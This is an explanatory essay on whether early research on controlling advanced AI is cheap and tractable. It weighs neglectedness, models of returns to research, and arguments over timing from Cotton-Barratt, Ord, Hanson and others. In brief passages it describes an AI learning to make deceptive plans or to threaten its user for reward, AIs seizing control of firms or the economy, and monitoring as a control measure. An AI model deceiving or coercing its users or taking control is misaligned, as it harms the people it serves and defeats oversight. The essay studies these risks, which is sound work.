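# Is early research on controlling advanced AI cheap and tractable?

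## What the claim says

AI control research is technical work on making advanced AI systems do what their makers intend. The worry is that engineers may learn to build machines more capable than people before they learn to direct them, and that such a machine would pursue something nobody wanted. The subject was speculative for most of the twentieth century and grew into a small research field in the 2000s and 2010s. This was well before the systems it concerned existed, so its supporters had to explain why anyone should fund it so early.

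One argument for the claim is that few methods for controlling advanced AI exist, so the easy discoveries have yet to be made and the next advances should cost little. This reasoning relies on diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that people take the best opportunities first, so each later dollar or year of work achieves less. By the same reasoning, a dollar should achieve the most in a field that has received almost nothing.

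The claim is rarely stated this plainly in print. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the problem to a wide audience, came near it in a 2015 interview with The Register, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*. He found it hard to see how "three extra people or an extra million dollars" would make the world noticeably more peaceful, but thought the same money would be well spent on controlling AI. The nearest statement is probably in *A possible stance for AI control research* by Paul Christiano, a theorist who was then writing a series of essays on the subject. He guessed that a newcomer would find no more than a handful of full-time researchers on the most promising problems. The newcomer could start with easy versions of the problem and gradually make them harder. Neither man estimated what a result would cost. Both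 left readers to infer that the next result would be cheap because few people had tried, and most of the difficulty lies in that inference.

### Two meanings of "AI control"

Christiano's *Scalable AI control* defines AI control broadly, as the problem of getting AI systems to do what we want, to the best of their abilities. More precisely, the goal is to shrink any gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other values. This includes alignment, which means giving an AI system the aims its makers intend, and restrictions on what a system can do, whatever its aims.

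Since about 2023, "AI control" has also had a narrower meaning. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, use the term for limiting the harm a model could do if its aims turned out to be wrong, for example by monitoring its actions or restricting its access to other computers. According to the textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, alignment tries to design systems so that human and machine preferences don't diverge, while control deals with the consequences if they do. Joe Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* similarly distinguishes an AI's motivations from its options. Under the narrow meaning, control competes with alignment for staff. The title of Mark Xu's essay *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* makes sense only under this meaning.

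The argument that early progress is cheap predates the narrow use of "control" and concerns the whole problem, including alignment. Containing a model of roughly human ability for a few years is a smaller job than making AI of any ability do what its makers intend, so evidence that containment is cheap would not establish that solving the whole problem is.

### The field in 2014 and 2015

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, surveyed the field in 2015 and found that it was very small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical foundations, had received about $1.2 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a yearly budget of about $1 million for work on all kinds of threats to human survival. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and more than 300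 applicants had requested nearly $100 million in total. The Future of Life Institute also gave a grant for Christiano's essays, collected as *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*.

Researchers also had little to test their ideas on. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the work before 2014 as largely theoretical, with experiments increasing only as deep learning (the training of large neural networks) gave people a clearer picture of what advanced AI might look like. Christiano conceded that the gap he wanted to close did not seem to exist yet. He gave the example of a user who presses a button to reward a learning machine whenever it does a task well. This would have controlled the machines of the time well, but none was capable enough to make it worth the effort.

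Once a machine plans parties better than its user, it will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not they are good. It may also find that deceiving or threatening the user earns more reward than doing the work. Christiano therefore asked for scalable methods, ones that keep working as AI systems become more capable. The request was sensible, but it required researchers to fix a failure that nobody could yet produce.

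### Cost, neglectedness, tractability and return

To see how the terms fit together, suppose that proofreaders have spent ten hours on a long book, that 800 misprints remain, and that the proofreaders would catch 160 of them in another ten hours.

The *cost* is whatever the work uses up, here mainly the readers' time. *Neglectedness* is how few resources the problem has received so far. Here it has received ten hours, so one more hour is a 10% increase. *Tractability* is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Doubling the hours would remove 160 of 800 misprints, or 20%. The *marginal return* is what the next unit of work achieves, given the resources already used. The next hour is a tenth of a doubling, so it should remove about 2% of the remaining misprints, or about 16.

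80,000 Hours multiplies the same quantities and adds *scale*, the good that a complete solution would do:

good done per extra hour = scale × tractability × neglectedness

The claim about early research depends almost entirely on neglectedness. If the proofreaders had already worked a hundred hours, one more hour would be an increase of 1%. With tractability unchanged, it would remove only 0.2% of the remaining misprints, a tenth of the share that an extra hour removes after ten hours. The earlier hour is more useful even if the misprints themselves are the same.

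Progress on AI control is hard to measure. A research problem may be solved all at once or not at all, so tractability has to account for the chance of solving it as well as the share solved. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as certainly solving a tenth of it. Its tractability scale runs from 0.01% to 100% of a problem solved per doubling of effort. It considers tractability typically the hardest factor to score, because doing so means predicting work that nobody has done.

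"Cheap" can also mean several things, because control research uses money, researchers' time and computing power, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. In 2015 applicants wanted about ten times the money on offer, which suggests that money was scarce. But Open Philanthropy also noted that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning, and more funding does not quickly produce such people. A result that needs little money can still take a lot of time from the few people able to get it.

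Even neglectedness is hard to measure, since it depends on whose work one counts. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that the usual figures left out relevant university research done under other labels, so the field was less neglected than it looked. Christiano knew about the neighbouring work, but thought that only a vanishingly small fraction of it was aimed at control. Neglect also varied by topic. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch gave admittedly subjective scores, in retrospect, for how neglected each area had been in 2015. He gave nine out of ten to the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners and five to work on keeping systems reliable when their inputs differ from their training data.

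More basically, a short list of methods doesn't show that research is cheap. The list may be short because nobody tried, or because the problem is hard and sensible people stayed away. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health but has very few institutes studying its causes, partly because many scientists think it very hard to stop. Bostrom told The Register that the control problem had been "almost completely ignored until recently". If that is right, the 2015 list was short because almost nobody had tried, and it is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

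### Four claims in one

Someone who calls early control research cheap may mean that the next result costs little, that the whole job costs little, that the results are worth having, or that the results will be enough to solve the problem. People often confuse these claims, but each can be true while the next is false.

The next step in a project can take little effort even if the whole project takes a great deal. Another hour on the manuscript catches 16 misprints, but the book may still need four hundred hours. Under Christiano's plan for the field, researchers likewise begin with easy versions of the problem and then give up their convenient assumptions one by one, so each stage is harder than the last. Researchers can use a run of quick early successes to estimate how much effort the early stages take, but the total could still be enormous.

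A programme can cost little in total and still change nothing, for instance because others would have done the same work later and better. Open Philanthropy took that possibility seriously in 2015. It thought that the largest risks were probably decades away, and that other people might do the most important work once the dangers were closer and easier to understand.

Progress can also do little good if safe AI remains much more expensive than unsafe AI. Christiano gives an example in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where a safe AI system is 10% efficient if it costs ten times as much as the cheapest system, safe or unsafe, that does the same task. If research raises safe systems from 1% efficiency to 10%, their cost falls by 90%, but users can still save 90% by choosing the unsafe version. Christiano doubted that laws or agreements among developers would hold against such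 a large incentive, but thought society could probably cope if the saving were only 10%. He therefore valued the move from 10% to 90% efficiency more than the move from 1% to 10%.

If the cheap advances are the ones at the bottom of that scale, they may be worth little until someone makes the expensive ones. This weakens the case for early research based on its low cost but doesn't defeat it, because the early work may be a necessary step toward the later gains. Christiano also allowed for a world in which AI develops so fast that the first project leaves everyone else behind. Such a project could tolerate a tenfold handicap, so 10% efficiency might be enough.

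Finally, research can be valuable without solving the whole problem. Xu calls the narrower kind of AI control tractable and neglected, and thinks it can make the arrival of advanced AI go a lot better. *The Case Against AI Control Research* replies that most of the researchers who develop these methods do not expect them to carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Both statements can be true, since the methods could help with less capable systems and still fail on superintelligence.

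Which meaning matters depends on who is asking. A donor with a million dollars needs the next results to be cheap and worth having, and can ignore the total cost as long as others will continue the research. Bostrom's remark about spending "on the margin" depends only on the next results in this way. A government that wants to know whether research will make advanced AI safe in time needs to know the total cost and whether the research will be enough. The price of the next result is of little use to it.

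### Why immaturity cuts both ways

The argument that early research is cheap treats a young field like an old one whose easy problems are all still unsolved. This is partly right, since nobody has yet claimed the simple results. 80,000 Hours also points out that a problem nobody has worked on could easily prove more solvable than people think, so even a failed first attempt gives some information about how hard it is.

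But a young field also lacks the things that make research quicker in an older one. In *A cause can be too neglected*, the Effective Altruism Forum writer saulius came to this view through obscure problems in animal welfare, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Almost nobody worked on these problems, which saulius at first saw as an advantage. It was also a drawback, because the first researchers had to gather the basic knowledge themselves. A comment under the post adds that set-up costs use up a small investment, while a larger one gets past them to better returns. Donny Feng, also on the Forum, describes the usual result as an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a period of rapid growth and a levelling off.

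80,000 Hours is more doubtful. It accepts that returns might rise at very small scales within a problem, but it thinks the information from early attempts may cancel this effect, and it expects diminishing returns as a general rule. That is probably fair for most of the problems on its list. But only a handful of people worked on control research in 2015, so the exception could well have applied to that field.

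Two of the shortages in early research were severe, and one was the lack of test systems. Christiano considered building substitutes, such as a game in which a simple learning program with goals that are hard to explain plays the human and a far more powerful program plays the assistant. He saw that the game could mislead. The simple program might just pass its reward signal to the assistant, which would solve the game but not help real people, who have no such signal to pass on. The game might also be hard for reasons that don't apply in reality. Building a good substitute was itself a research project that needed funding before the supposedly cheap results could begin.

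The field also lacked agreement on which questions to study. MIRI derived its research problems from a particular picture of how advanced AI would work, and most of the critics Christiano knew rejected that picture. He wrote that this left no good rules for settling the argument, and that even a spectacular success on MIRI's agenda would not address their concerns. In a field like this, the first work goes into agreeing on the questions, which answers none of them but is needed for all the work that follows.

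By December 2026, companies sell general-purpose AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, so researchers can observe failures of control methods that they once had to imagine. The field has its own routes for training, funding and publishing, which Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likens to a parallel universe beside ordinary academic science. Some of the set-up work needed in 2015 has therefore been done, and some of the easy problems have been solved.

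## Mathematical models of returns to research

The proofreading example worked because anyone can count the misprints a reader catches in ten hours, but nobody has a comparable figure for an unsolved research problem. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, began a series of posts on how to choose among problems of unknown difficulty. His examples included fusion power, Goldbach's conjecture and a written description of human values, and he thought nobody could estimate their difficulty even to within a factor of ten. His models take this uncertainty into account to estimate roughly what the next million dollars might achieve. They are the best mathematical support for the claim that early research is cheap, but they rest on assumptions that a young field may not meet.

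### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty D, the total resources needed to solve it. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches D, when the whole problem is solved. He admits this is a simplification, since researchers can be lucky or unlucky and some funding achieves more than other funding. Nobody knows D in advance, so a donor can only estimate how likely each value is.

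Suppose D lies between $1 million and $10 billion. Cotton-Barratt spreads belief evenly over the logarithm of D, so that every factor of ten gets the same probability. This range covers four factors of ten, so D has a 25% chance of lying between $1 million and $10 million and the same chance of lying between $1 billion and $10 billion. He calls this the box model, and the distribution looks like a box on a chart with a logarithmic axis. Spreading belief evenly over dollars would instead put 90% of it above $1 billion, which amounts to being confident that the problem is hard.

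Call the lower end of the box x and the upper end y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, spending $100 million gives a 50% chance, and each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points, whatever the starting total. This pattern is called logarithmic returns.

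A donor usually arrives after other people have spent some money and failed. Failure up to z rules out every difficulty below z, which makes the remaining values likelier. Before any work, the chance that the next unit of spending after z is the one that solves the problem is 1/(z ln(y/x)), the slope of the formula above. The chance that the problem is still unsolved at z is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the slope by that chance gives the figure the donor needs:

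chance of success per extra unit, after failing up to z = 1 / (z (ln y − ln z))

The lower end x has dropped out. Once spending has passed the point where success first became possible, it makes no difference where that point was. With y at $10 billion, the formula gives these results:

| Spent so far without success | Chance that an extra $1 million solves the problem | Chance that doubling the total solves it |
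|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.4% | 10% |
| $100 million | 0.2% | 15% |
| $1 billion | 0.04% | 30% |

An extra $1 million is about 33 times as likely to succeed after $10 million has been spent without success as after $1 billion has. The ratio is less than 100 because failure rules out the lower difficulties. After $1 billion, only a tenfold range of difficulties remains, so each part of that range is more likely than it was before.

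The same effect distorts the model near the top of the range. The chance of success per dollar falls until about $3.7 billion and then rises, because the model assumes the problem will be solved by $10 billion. No real problem comes with such a guarantee, so the formula is reliable only well below y.

### Doing without an upper limit

Some people may feel unable to name an upper limit at all. For them Cotton-Barratt suggests a belief with no built-in scale, which keeps the same shape whether one counts in dollars or in billions. Only a power law does this. After failure up to z it becomes a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values, and the formula is even shorter:

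chance of success per extra unit, after failing up to z = α / z

The number α sets how quickly the tail thins out. The corresponding quantity in the box model is 1/ln(y/z), which rises from 0.14 after $10 million to 0.43 after $1 billion. In the Pareto model α stays fixed, so the chance is a hundredth as large after a hundred times the spending. Early money therefore has a larger advantage in the Pareto model than in the box model. Cotton-Barratt credits this approach to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen. According to MIRI's *New Paper*, they used it to predict when people would have a clear idea of how much work remained before general AI, and concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a bell curve with the same median.

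The difficulty is choosing α, and Cotton-Barratt thought most people would find it easier to guess the width of a box. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a reason to choose α = 1, although his subject is how long things last. His mathematics can be applied to an unsolved problem if every unit of work has the same unknown chance k of solving it, and k is equally likely to take any value from 0 to some maximum K. Averaged over those values, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after z units of work is (1 − e^(−Kz))/(Kz). As z grows, this soon comes close to 1/(Kz), and the chance of success on the next unit comes close to 1/z.

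A falling chance of success per dollar doesn't by itself show that a field has used up its easy results. In Ord's derivation, every unit of work is equally productive, and the estimated chance falls only because each failure is evidence that k is small. Ord also lets k grow as a power of the work already done, as it might if researchers improved with practice, and the estimate still falls in proportion to 1/z. A high estimate at the start doesn't show that easy results exist either, since it may only reflect how little anyone has learned.

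With α = 1, every doubling of effort has a 50% chance of success, which is absurd for a new field. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example using Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which rests on the same reasoning. The rule would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year of the 1956 conference that helped to found AI research, and a 91% chance within ten years. Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model Epoch AI was explaining, changed the rule to use a lower chance for the first attempt. If that chance is 1 in 100, a hundred failures reduce the chance for the next attempt only to 1 in 200. The estimate stays almost level at first and falls as 1/z only later, which seems a better description of a hard problem that people have just started working on.

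### A field of many problems

Researchers may answer some of a field's questions even if nobody answers the central one. Cotton-Barratt's model of a whole field gives each problem its own difficulty and benefit. He assumes that the difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are, on average, as valuable as easier ones. He also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

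Suppose ten problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each, and each group of ten brings roughly the same total benefit. Solving the three groups takes $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, so each tenfold increase in spending buys about the same progress. Returns are again logarithmic, but this time the easy problems do run out. Cotton-Barratt expects roughly this pattern even if researchers know every cost and benefit in advance and always choose the best value first.

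He applied the model to 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work, and each later one takes 5% more than the one before. The hardest takes about 125 units, and the whole set takes about 2,610. (His post gives 2,484, which leaves out the hardest problem.) If researchers work from easiest to hardest, the first 50 problems require about 209 units, so half the field's benefit comes from 8% of the work.

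This is the most favorable version of the claim that early research takes little work, but it assumes that researchers can tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also considered researchers who can't tell, and who therefore put equal effort into every problem at once. They solve 16 problems in the first 200 units of work, compared with 49 if they had gone in order of difficulty, and they need about 755 units, or 29% of the total, to solve the first 50. Newcomers to a field probably know a little about which problems are easy, so the figure for a young field should lie between 8% and 29%.

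Working on all the problems at once also makes the value of an extra unit fall more slowly than it would under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2. Cotton-Barratt gave this result little weight because it depends on the list of problems running out, and most real fields find new questions as they grow.

Logarithmic returns are also only one possibility. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks opportunities by the good they do per dollar and assumes that their number follows a power law. If funders take the best opportunities first, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to 1/z^η, where z is total spending and η depends on how rare the best opportunities are. Setting η = 1 gives logarithmic returns. Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for the grants of GiveWell,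 a charity evaluator. At that value, a hundredfold increase in spending divides the value of the next dollar by about 5.6, compared with 100 under logarithmic returns.

Cotton-Barratt replied that he still favoured his own model for how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. He thought the power law might suit research funding, because a funder can always find plenty of mediocre projects. Neither had data to settle this important question. If η is well below 1 for control research, early money has only a modest advantage over later money.

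### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt unintentionally derived 80,000 Hours' formula, which multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness, from his model of a single problem.

He begins with a funder who is the only one working on a problem and who can either spend a dollar on research now or keep it for a year and spend it then. By the end of next year the total amount of research is the same. Spending now adds a chance of k/z that the solution arrives a year sooner, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, then:

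benefit of spending a dollar now = B × k × 1/z

B is the scale of the problem and 1/z is its neglectedness. That leaves k as the tractability, and the box model supplies its value:

k = p / ln(y/z)

Here p is the chance that someone solves the problem by the time total spending reaches y. Doubling resources gives a chance of about 0.7 × k of solving it, which connects k to 80,000 Hours' measure of progress per doubling.

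The funder could instead earn interest at a rate i, so they should keep funding research until kB/z falls to i. Cotton-Barratt assumes an interest rate of 3% and a k of 1/15, which roughly corresponds to an even chance of success before spending reaches a thousand times its present total. With these values, the funder should continue until total spending is about twice the yearly benefit of a solution.

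Most problems have several funders, and an extra dollar then mainly brings forward a solution that others would have reached anyway. If the world would find the solution in a year when it spends R on the problem, the dollar saves 1/R of that year. Cotton-Barratt averages this over the years in which success might come. He assumes that yearly spending grows at a steady rate and that other funders don't react to the extra dollar. The growth rate nearly cancels out, which leaves approximately:

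benefit per extra dollar = (B × p) / (R × ln(y/z)), with R now the current yearly spending

For nuclear fusion, he guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, current spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its present level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each extra dollar spent produces an expected benefit of 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

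Because the model is logarithmic, the estimated benefit is not very sensitive to the problem's difficulty, which is the least certain input. If a 50% chance of success required ten thousand times the present total, the benefit would fall to $11, so a hundredfold error about the difficulty changes the estimate by a factor of two. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness, provided the problem is soluble and might turn out to be easy.

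The estimate is more sensitive to errors about past spending. In the earlier example, $10 million had produced no solution, and an extra $1 million had a 1.4% chance of producing one. If a fuller count of relevant university research raised the $10 million to $100 million, that chance would drop to 0.2%. This uncertainty is serious for control research because there is no settled count of the relevant university work. The formula also treats a solution as useful whenever it comes, but control research has a deadline. Cotton-Barratt dealt with early and late arrivals of AI in separate work.

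### How much tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, there is a simple argument that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. The baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable gains 1 percentage point per doubling, so it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, to reach a 10% chance. Most solvable problems look easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling, and people have usually already solved important problems that easy. 80,000 Hours' scale for tractability covers a ten-thousandfold range, so the argument would rule out much of that range.

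Data on mathematical conjectures offer a partial check on whether returns to research are logarithmic. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a roughly constant chance of being resolved each year, with half still open after about a century. If total effort grew at a steady rate, that implies a constant chance of resolution per doubling of effort, as logarithmic returns require. If total effort doubled every 25 years, each doubling resolved about 16% of the conjectures still open. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data, which cover only conjectures that people remember as notable.

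The Riemann hypothesis used to be a standard example of a problem near the bottom of the range. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI system Claude. This is another very hard problem that turned out to have a reachable solution, but it is poor evidence about returns per doubling because the work relied on a tool that earlier mathematicians could not have bought at any price.

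The hundredfold range assumes logarithmic returns, so it cannot be used as evidence for them. It also assumes that the problem has a solution, that somebody has a plan for reaching it, and that enough work already exists for doubling it to be a meaningful measure. Tractability also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. If a team is about to finish one small piece of a larger problem, that piece is extremely tractable but the whole may be barely tractable, even though the team's work is the same under either definition.

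Within its limits, the argument favours early research. If tractability varies a hundredfold and neglectedness varies far more, a very neglected problem will usually be a good one to work on. A sceptic about early control research can accept this and still argue that controlling advanced AI is an exception.

### When the assumptions fail

The most common exception is a problem that nobody can solve with a small amount of work. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work, so the whole task takes at least 1,000. Suppose that a control problem needs at least $100 million of experiments on advanced systems. After $10 million has been spent, another $1 million has no chance of solving it, compared with 1.4% in the box model. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, allows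 for similar beliefs about when AI will arrive, such as certainty that it will not arrive within six years and ignorance about the timing after that.

Cotton-Barratt was not very worried by this, because a dollar spent now can still bring a distant solution forward. That is right if early work replaces later work. A proof or software might do that, but a study of imagined AI systems might save no later work if the real ones turn out differently.

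A similar difficulty arises if one sub-problem requires most of the work. Suppose the set of 100 problems gains one more that requires 10,000 units of work. After 2,610 units, researchers have solved 100 of the 101 problems but done only 21% of the work. They have achieved a great deal if each solution is useful separately, but nothing yet if the solutions are useful only together. In the second case, they could not have predicted from their quick successes how much work remained.

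The problem may also be impossible, which a Pareto distribution and a box with p = 1 both rule out. Suppose a donor starts with a 50% chance that a problem is impossible and otherwise uses the box from $1 million to $10 billion. After $10 million without success, the chance that the problem is soluble within the box has fallen from 50% to 43%, and an extra $1 million has a 0.6% chance of success. After $1 billion without success, those chances are 20% and 0.009%. Doubt about whether a solution exists lowers the value of all the research, especially late research.

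Failure is also harder to interpret than in these models, because a bad approach and a hard problem produce the same lack of results. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know whether each approach is sound or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. In one example, an approach has a 75% chance of being sound, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and sound approaches work twice as fast on an easy problem. After one unit of failed work on an approach, Wu's formulas give a 43% chance that it is sound and a 60% chance that the problem is hard. If a second approach then fails for just as long, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is sound also rises slightly, to 45%, because the difficulty of the problem explains more of its failure.

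Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the problem's difficulty were known, the researcher would never benefit from going back. If hard problems can be solved slowly, the researcher never stops trying new approaches, but if they are impossible, the researcher stops after a limited number. In this model, a handful of failed ideas, which is all that control research had in 2015, is weak evidence that the whole problem is hopeless, and weak evidence against the ideas themselves.

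Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to attack them. Doubling the budget for teleportation research would be pointless, even if the budget were small. Cotton-Barratt allows for such cases by multiplying tractability by a correction factor. For sending people to other stars, he says, the factor is close to zero because present spending is so far from any plausible solution. The correction is sensible, but users of the formula have to estimate the factor themselves, which means answering most of the original question.

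In the model of a whole field, a good deal depends on the assumption that benefit and difficulty are unrelated. Cotton-Barratt notes that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the largest benefits. The opposite can also happen. In his set of 100 problems the easiest 50 always take 8% of the effort, but their share of the benefit changes greatly:

| How the benefit of a problem depends on its difficulty | Share of all benefit from the easiest 50 problems |
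|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to difficulty | 92% |
| Does not depend on difficulty | 50% |
| Rises with the square root of difficulty | 23% |
| Rises in proportion to difficulty | 8% |

In the bottom row of the table, early research yields no more benefit per unit of effort than late research, because 8% of the effort produces 8% of the benefit. Christiano valued the later gains in the efficiency of safe AI above the early ones. If the later gains are also harder to achieve, the more valuable results take more effort, and control research belongs in the lower half of the table.

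None of these formulas works at the start of a field. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as past spending approaches zero, so the first dollar would do infinite good. Returns stay finite in the set of 100 problems because each takes at least 1 unit of work to solve. Doubling the work from 1 unit to 2 solves about one more problem, while doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000 solves 14 more. *Part 4* (2015) of Cotton-Barratt's series acknowledges that the logarithm fails here. It mentions Roland Wagner-Döbler's counts of leading contributors, which followed a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones. With a square root, each doubling of resources makes the next unit about 29% less productive, compared with 50% for a logarithm.

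The models also leave out the work of setting up a field. Suppose researchers need 200 units of preparation to build test systems and agree on the questions before they can solve the first of the 100 problems. The easiest ten problems take 13 units in the original model and 213 with the preparation included, about 17 times as much. The hardest ten take about 1,015 units in either case.

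## Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

Most of the formulas above include how much work a problem has received but not when people did it. Timing matters a great deal for control research. Researchers who start early know little about the machines that will need controlling and may study the wrong ones. Waiting would let them learn much more, but they may run out of time. A first result that takes little effort could still be a poor use of that effort if it would produce something better ten years later.

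### Ord's five effects

In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to determine which kinds of work should be done early and which should be done late. His essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, covers threats to human survival in general and uses AI as a main example.

One of Ord's effects, which he calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to deal with it. He imagines a woman who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI was not the most serious threat, that she chose a minor part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thinks she left too much to luck. He found it quite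 plausible, though he did not calculate the figure, that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

The other four effects favour an early start. *Course setting* is work on which direction to take, and an early change of direction prevents more wasted effort than a late one. *Self-improvement* is any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred later hours. *Serial depth* is the number of steps that people must take one after another. A builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, however many workers are available.

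Ord concluded that people worried about these risks should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting. Most of the specific research could come later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. He also guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as other work. If both guesses use later research as the baseline, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred hours of research that year. Early research would have to be extremely cheap to make up that difference.

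He made exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk was real, win the respect of academics or keep supporters interested, but he valued such research more for those effects than for its results. One reader who commented on the essay thought that concrete work deserved more credit. The reader argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, unlike talk about research, which attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that somebody has to do the work eventually, and that doing it teaches things planning can't, much as programmers learn by building something small and seeing how it works.

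Another reader suggested that people who start early do a larger share of the total work. An anonymous commenter replied that anyone who solves the easy problems leaves harder ones for everybody else, so the gain and the loss should cancel out. If nobody solves the easy problems now, they will still be easy in ten years, and probably easier with better tools, so the low cost of early research is not by itself a reason to hurry. The commenter made an exception for fields where each piece of work leads other people to do more, but doubted that AI safety was one of them. It probably is one if good research draws more researchers into the field.

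### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that people should wait before spending money on most distant problems, because they will know more later and the money they save will grow. He thinks anyone who wants to spend early on AI has to show that it is an exception.

Hanson thinks most of the work on any technology goes into fixing actual faults, which requires actual machines. Even when engineers look for failures that have never happened, they start from a detailed design. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke, and then change the plan. Nobody can do this with an abstract description of a plant. At any time, people can think in general terms about what might go wrong, but Hanson thought a hundred people, or perhaps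 ten, would be enough for that.

Hanson compares early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argues that they could have done nothing useful, and that founding a field to study nuclear war would have been silly. He thinks the time needed to build a field should roughly match the time left before anyone needs it.

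Hanson accepts one main exception, a sudden local takeoff known in this debate as "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds a key insight, and its AI system quickly goes from negligible to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Nobody could predict the date or intervene afterwards, so all the safety work would have to be done beforehand. In 2017 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, this was still the main reason for society to be concerned about AI risk at that point.

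Such a takeoff is more likely if innovation is "lumpy", meaning that progress comes from a few large discoveries rather than many small improvements. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 0.5% each year and nearly 10% over the next twenty years, which is enough to justify some work now. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it will take two centuries, give or take 10%. Hanson thinks the historical evidence points to small improvements. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

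In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) could not see why early work on control would be especially valuable unless AI advances in unusually large jumps. If progress is gradual, he expected many competing firms to sell systems of similar ability, and their customers to deal with most problems as they appeared. For example, a taxi company would soon replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to passengers. An AI that seized control of a firm or an army could do more damage, but people have long experience of coups, and Hanson thought existing safeguards and liability insurance would usually be enough.

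Hanson also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, for example, and few people now listen to them. This is a stronger objection to loud campaigning than to research. Hanson thought that a hundred cautious experts could give warnings without losing the public's trust, as long as a hundred thousand fans were not loudly doing the same.

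Hanson's argument permits more early research than it first seems to. He wants a few skilled people to follow every distant problem so that they can tell others when to start working on it. A hundred people would have been far more than the handful Christiano could find working on the most promising control problems in the mid-2010s. Hanson gives a reason not to expand the field quickly, but he doesn't object to its first few researchers, and the claim that early results are cheap is mainly about their work.

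### What a late start could miss

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about AI and philosophy, answered Hanson's 2017 remark in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019) with several reasons for urgency that don't require a sudden takeoff. Safe systems may cost much more to build and run, so if the first human-level systems are unsafe, safe ones may never catch up. AIs could take over the economy at a pace that is slow for them but still fast for people. And by the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, systems far beyond human ability may be close.

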